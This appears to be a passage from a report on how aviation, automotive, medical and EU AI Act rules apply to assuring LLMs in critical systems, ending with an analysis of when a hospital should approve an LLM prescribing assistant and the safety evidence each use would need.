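None of the main rules and standards gives deployers a complete, settled method for assuring an LLM in a critical system.

| Document | Status | Does it cover LLMs? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Not yet |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Reportedly, within limits |
| ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles | Published specification | In principle, with few methods that suit them |
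| ISO/IEC TS 22440 on functional safety | Draft as of June | Not settled |
| US medical device law | In force, with policy on generative AI under discussion | Yes, if the intended use makes the software a device |
| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | Law, with staggered dates | Yes, if the use is high-risk |

#### Aviation

EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, on November 10, 2025. It translates the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into specifications for aviation, and covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning at levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's announcement leaves generative AI for a later extension, although an LLM's next-token prediction could be considered unsupervised learning. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and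 that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

EASA didn't mention LLMs when it announced the draft of the concept paper's third issue in June, but the blogger mefby reports that the 239-page text explicitly includes them. Both accounts may be right. A slide in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* appears to give LLMs as an example of hybrid AI, which mixes techniques such as machine learning and symbolic reasoning. An extension to hybrid AI could therefore include LLMs even if a short announcement didn't mention them.

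The difference has little legal effect for now, because the paper is only guidance. Comments on it closed on August 12. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the new rules, bases them on the second issue, which covers only machine learning at levels 1 and 2. An aircraft maker could use the third issue to prepare an application, but not to prove that its LLM complies with a rule.

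#### Cars and industrial equipment

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles generally. Several of its methods for value alignment are hard for a deployer to apply to an LLM. Feakins and colleagues match "reward modelling" to training on human feedback, which is expensive and mostly under the provider's control. They match "value specification" to instructions in the prompt, which a carmaker can supply but the model may not follow.

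ISO/IEC TS 22440 will cover AI in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. In June, ELISA listed it as a draft with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It follows a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, additional methods can fill the gaps for the second, and no known methods are enough for the third. A closed LLM that makes safety decisions would probably belong in the third class today, while the simple guard around it could belong in the first.

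#### Medicine in the United States

The FDA regulates software as a medical device according to its intended use, whether or not it contains an LLM. The agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in August to gather views, and the paper creates no new duties. Until the agency issues guidance, a manufacturer has to use the existing routes to authorisation and agree with the FDA on what evidence is enough.

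Some software for health professionals falls outside these rules. One condition, set by the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. A hospital might argue that its pharmacists can do this for the assistant's drafts. But being able to review a recommendation is weak evidence that people do so, as the experiments on automation bias show.

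#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has been in force since August 1, 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Under the text as passed, the high-risk duties were to apply from August 2, 2026 to a list of uses that includes emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Because the dates may change, deployers will need to check the version in force before planning around them.

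The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and adequate accuracy. An organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become its "provider" and take on most of these duties, even though another company trained the model. This makes the data requirement awkward, because the training data must suit the intended purpose. Separate rules oblige makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, but this reveals much less than access to the data would.

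Aircraft follow a different route. Article 108 requires aviation rules to take the high-risk requirements into account, so EASA is writing its own specifications.

### Should approval wait for better methods?

Those who want to wait can point to the table of claims, where four of the eight lack adequate support, at least for a closed model. These four include the pharmacist's check, on which the whole design depends. CISA and its partners already advise against letting LLMs make safety decisions, and Utah's licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. AI agents are also at the beginning of a process that aviation and car engineering have already gone through. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that those fields matured only once they had assurance levels graded by consequence, which let different organisations use the same kind of evidence.

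Early approval can also weaken the incentive to find better methods. If a provider can sell a model to hospitals without disclosing how it trained the model, it has little reason to disclose more later. Restrictions also tend to loosen over time, as in Utah's plan for Doctronic.

The case for restricted approval is that risk depends on how the AI is used. EASA wants the assurance effort to match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI, and its rule of thumb for fully checked tools follows from this. The agency has also studied restricted uses, including an LLM-based troubleshooting assistant in a project with Lufthansa Group listed on its 2025 conference agenda (EASA, 2025).

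Waiting can also do harm. The pharmacists in Liu and colleagues' experiment missed far more inappropriate prescriptions without the model's alerts than with them. According to mefby, EASA's draft would let an AI system's required assurance level drop by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never where a failure would be catastrophic. The draft also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal work to collect evidence.

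The two views can be tested by asking which unsupported claims each use of the model needs:

| Use in the hospital | What the safety case must show | Reasonable decision now |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM drafts orders that nobody treating patients sees | The system protects patient data and doesn't disrupt other systems | Approve |
| The LLM checks orders that doctors wrote | Pharmacists still check as carefully as before | Approve a trial that measures this with planted errors |
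| The LLM drafts orders and a pharmacist approves them | All eight claims | Allow only a small trial in which a pharmacist first writes an independent order |
| The LLM sends orders to the ward by itself | The model meets the limit of one in 100,000 without a pharmacist | Refuse |

For the last use, the hospital would need 300,000 drafts without a harmful one. Producing them would take 150 days, and marking them would take about 11,650 hours. Even then, claims 5 to 7 would be unresolved.

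Waiting is therefore right for uses that depend on unsupported claims, but the same gaps don't justify refusing the first two uses. In the small trial, the independent order replaces much of the doubtful evidence about catch rates. It also removes most of the time savings expected from the assistant, so the hospital will be under pressure to drop the independent order.

An approval should therefore name the model version, the wards, the level of authority and an expiry date, and any wider use should need a new decision. It should also state when the hospital must stop using the assistant. If the assistant runs at full scale and exactly meets its limit, about seven harmful orders a year will reach patients, and three or more will do so in only about 2% of months. The hospital could suspend the assistant whenever staff find three in a month. Since many harmful orders go unnoticed, the hospital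 should investigate even one or two.
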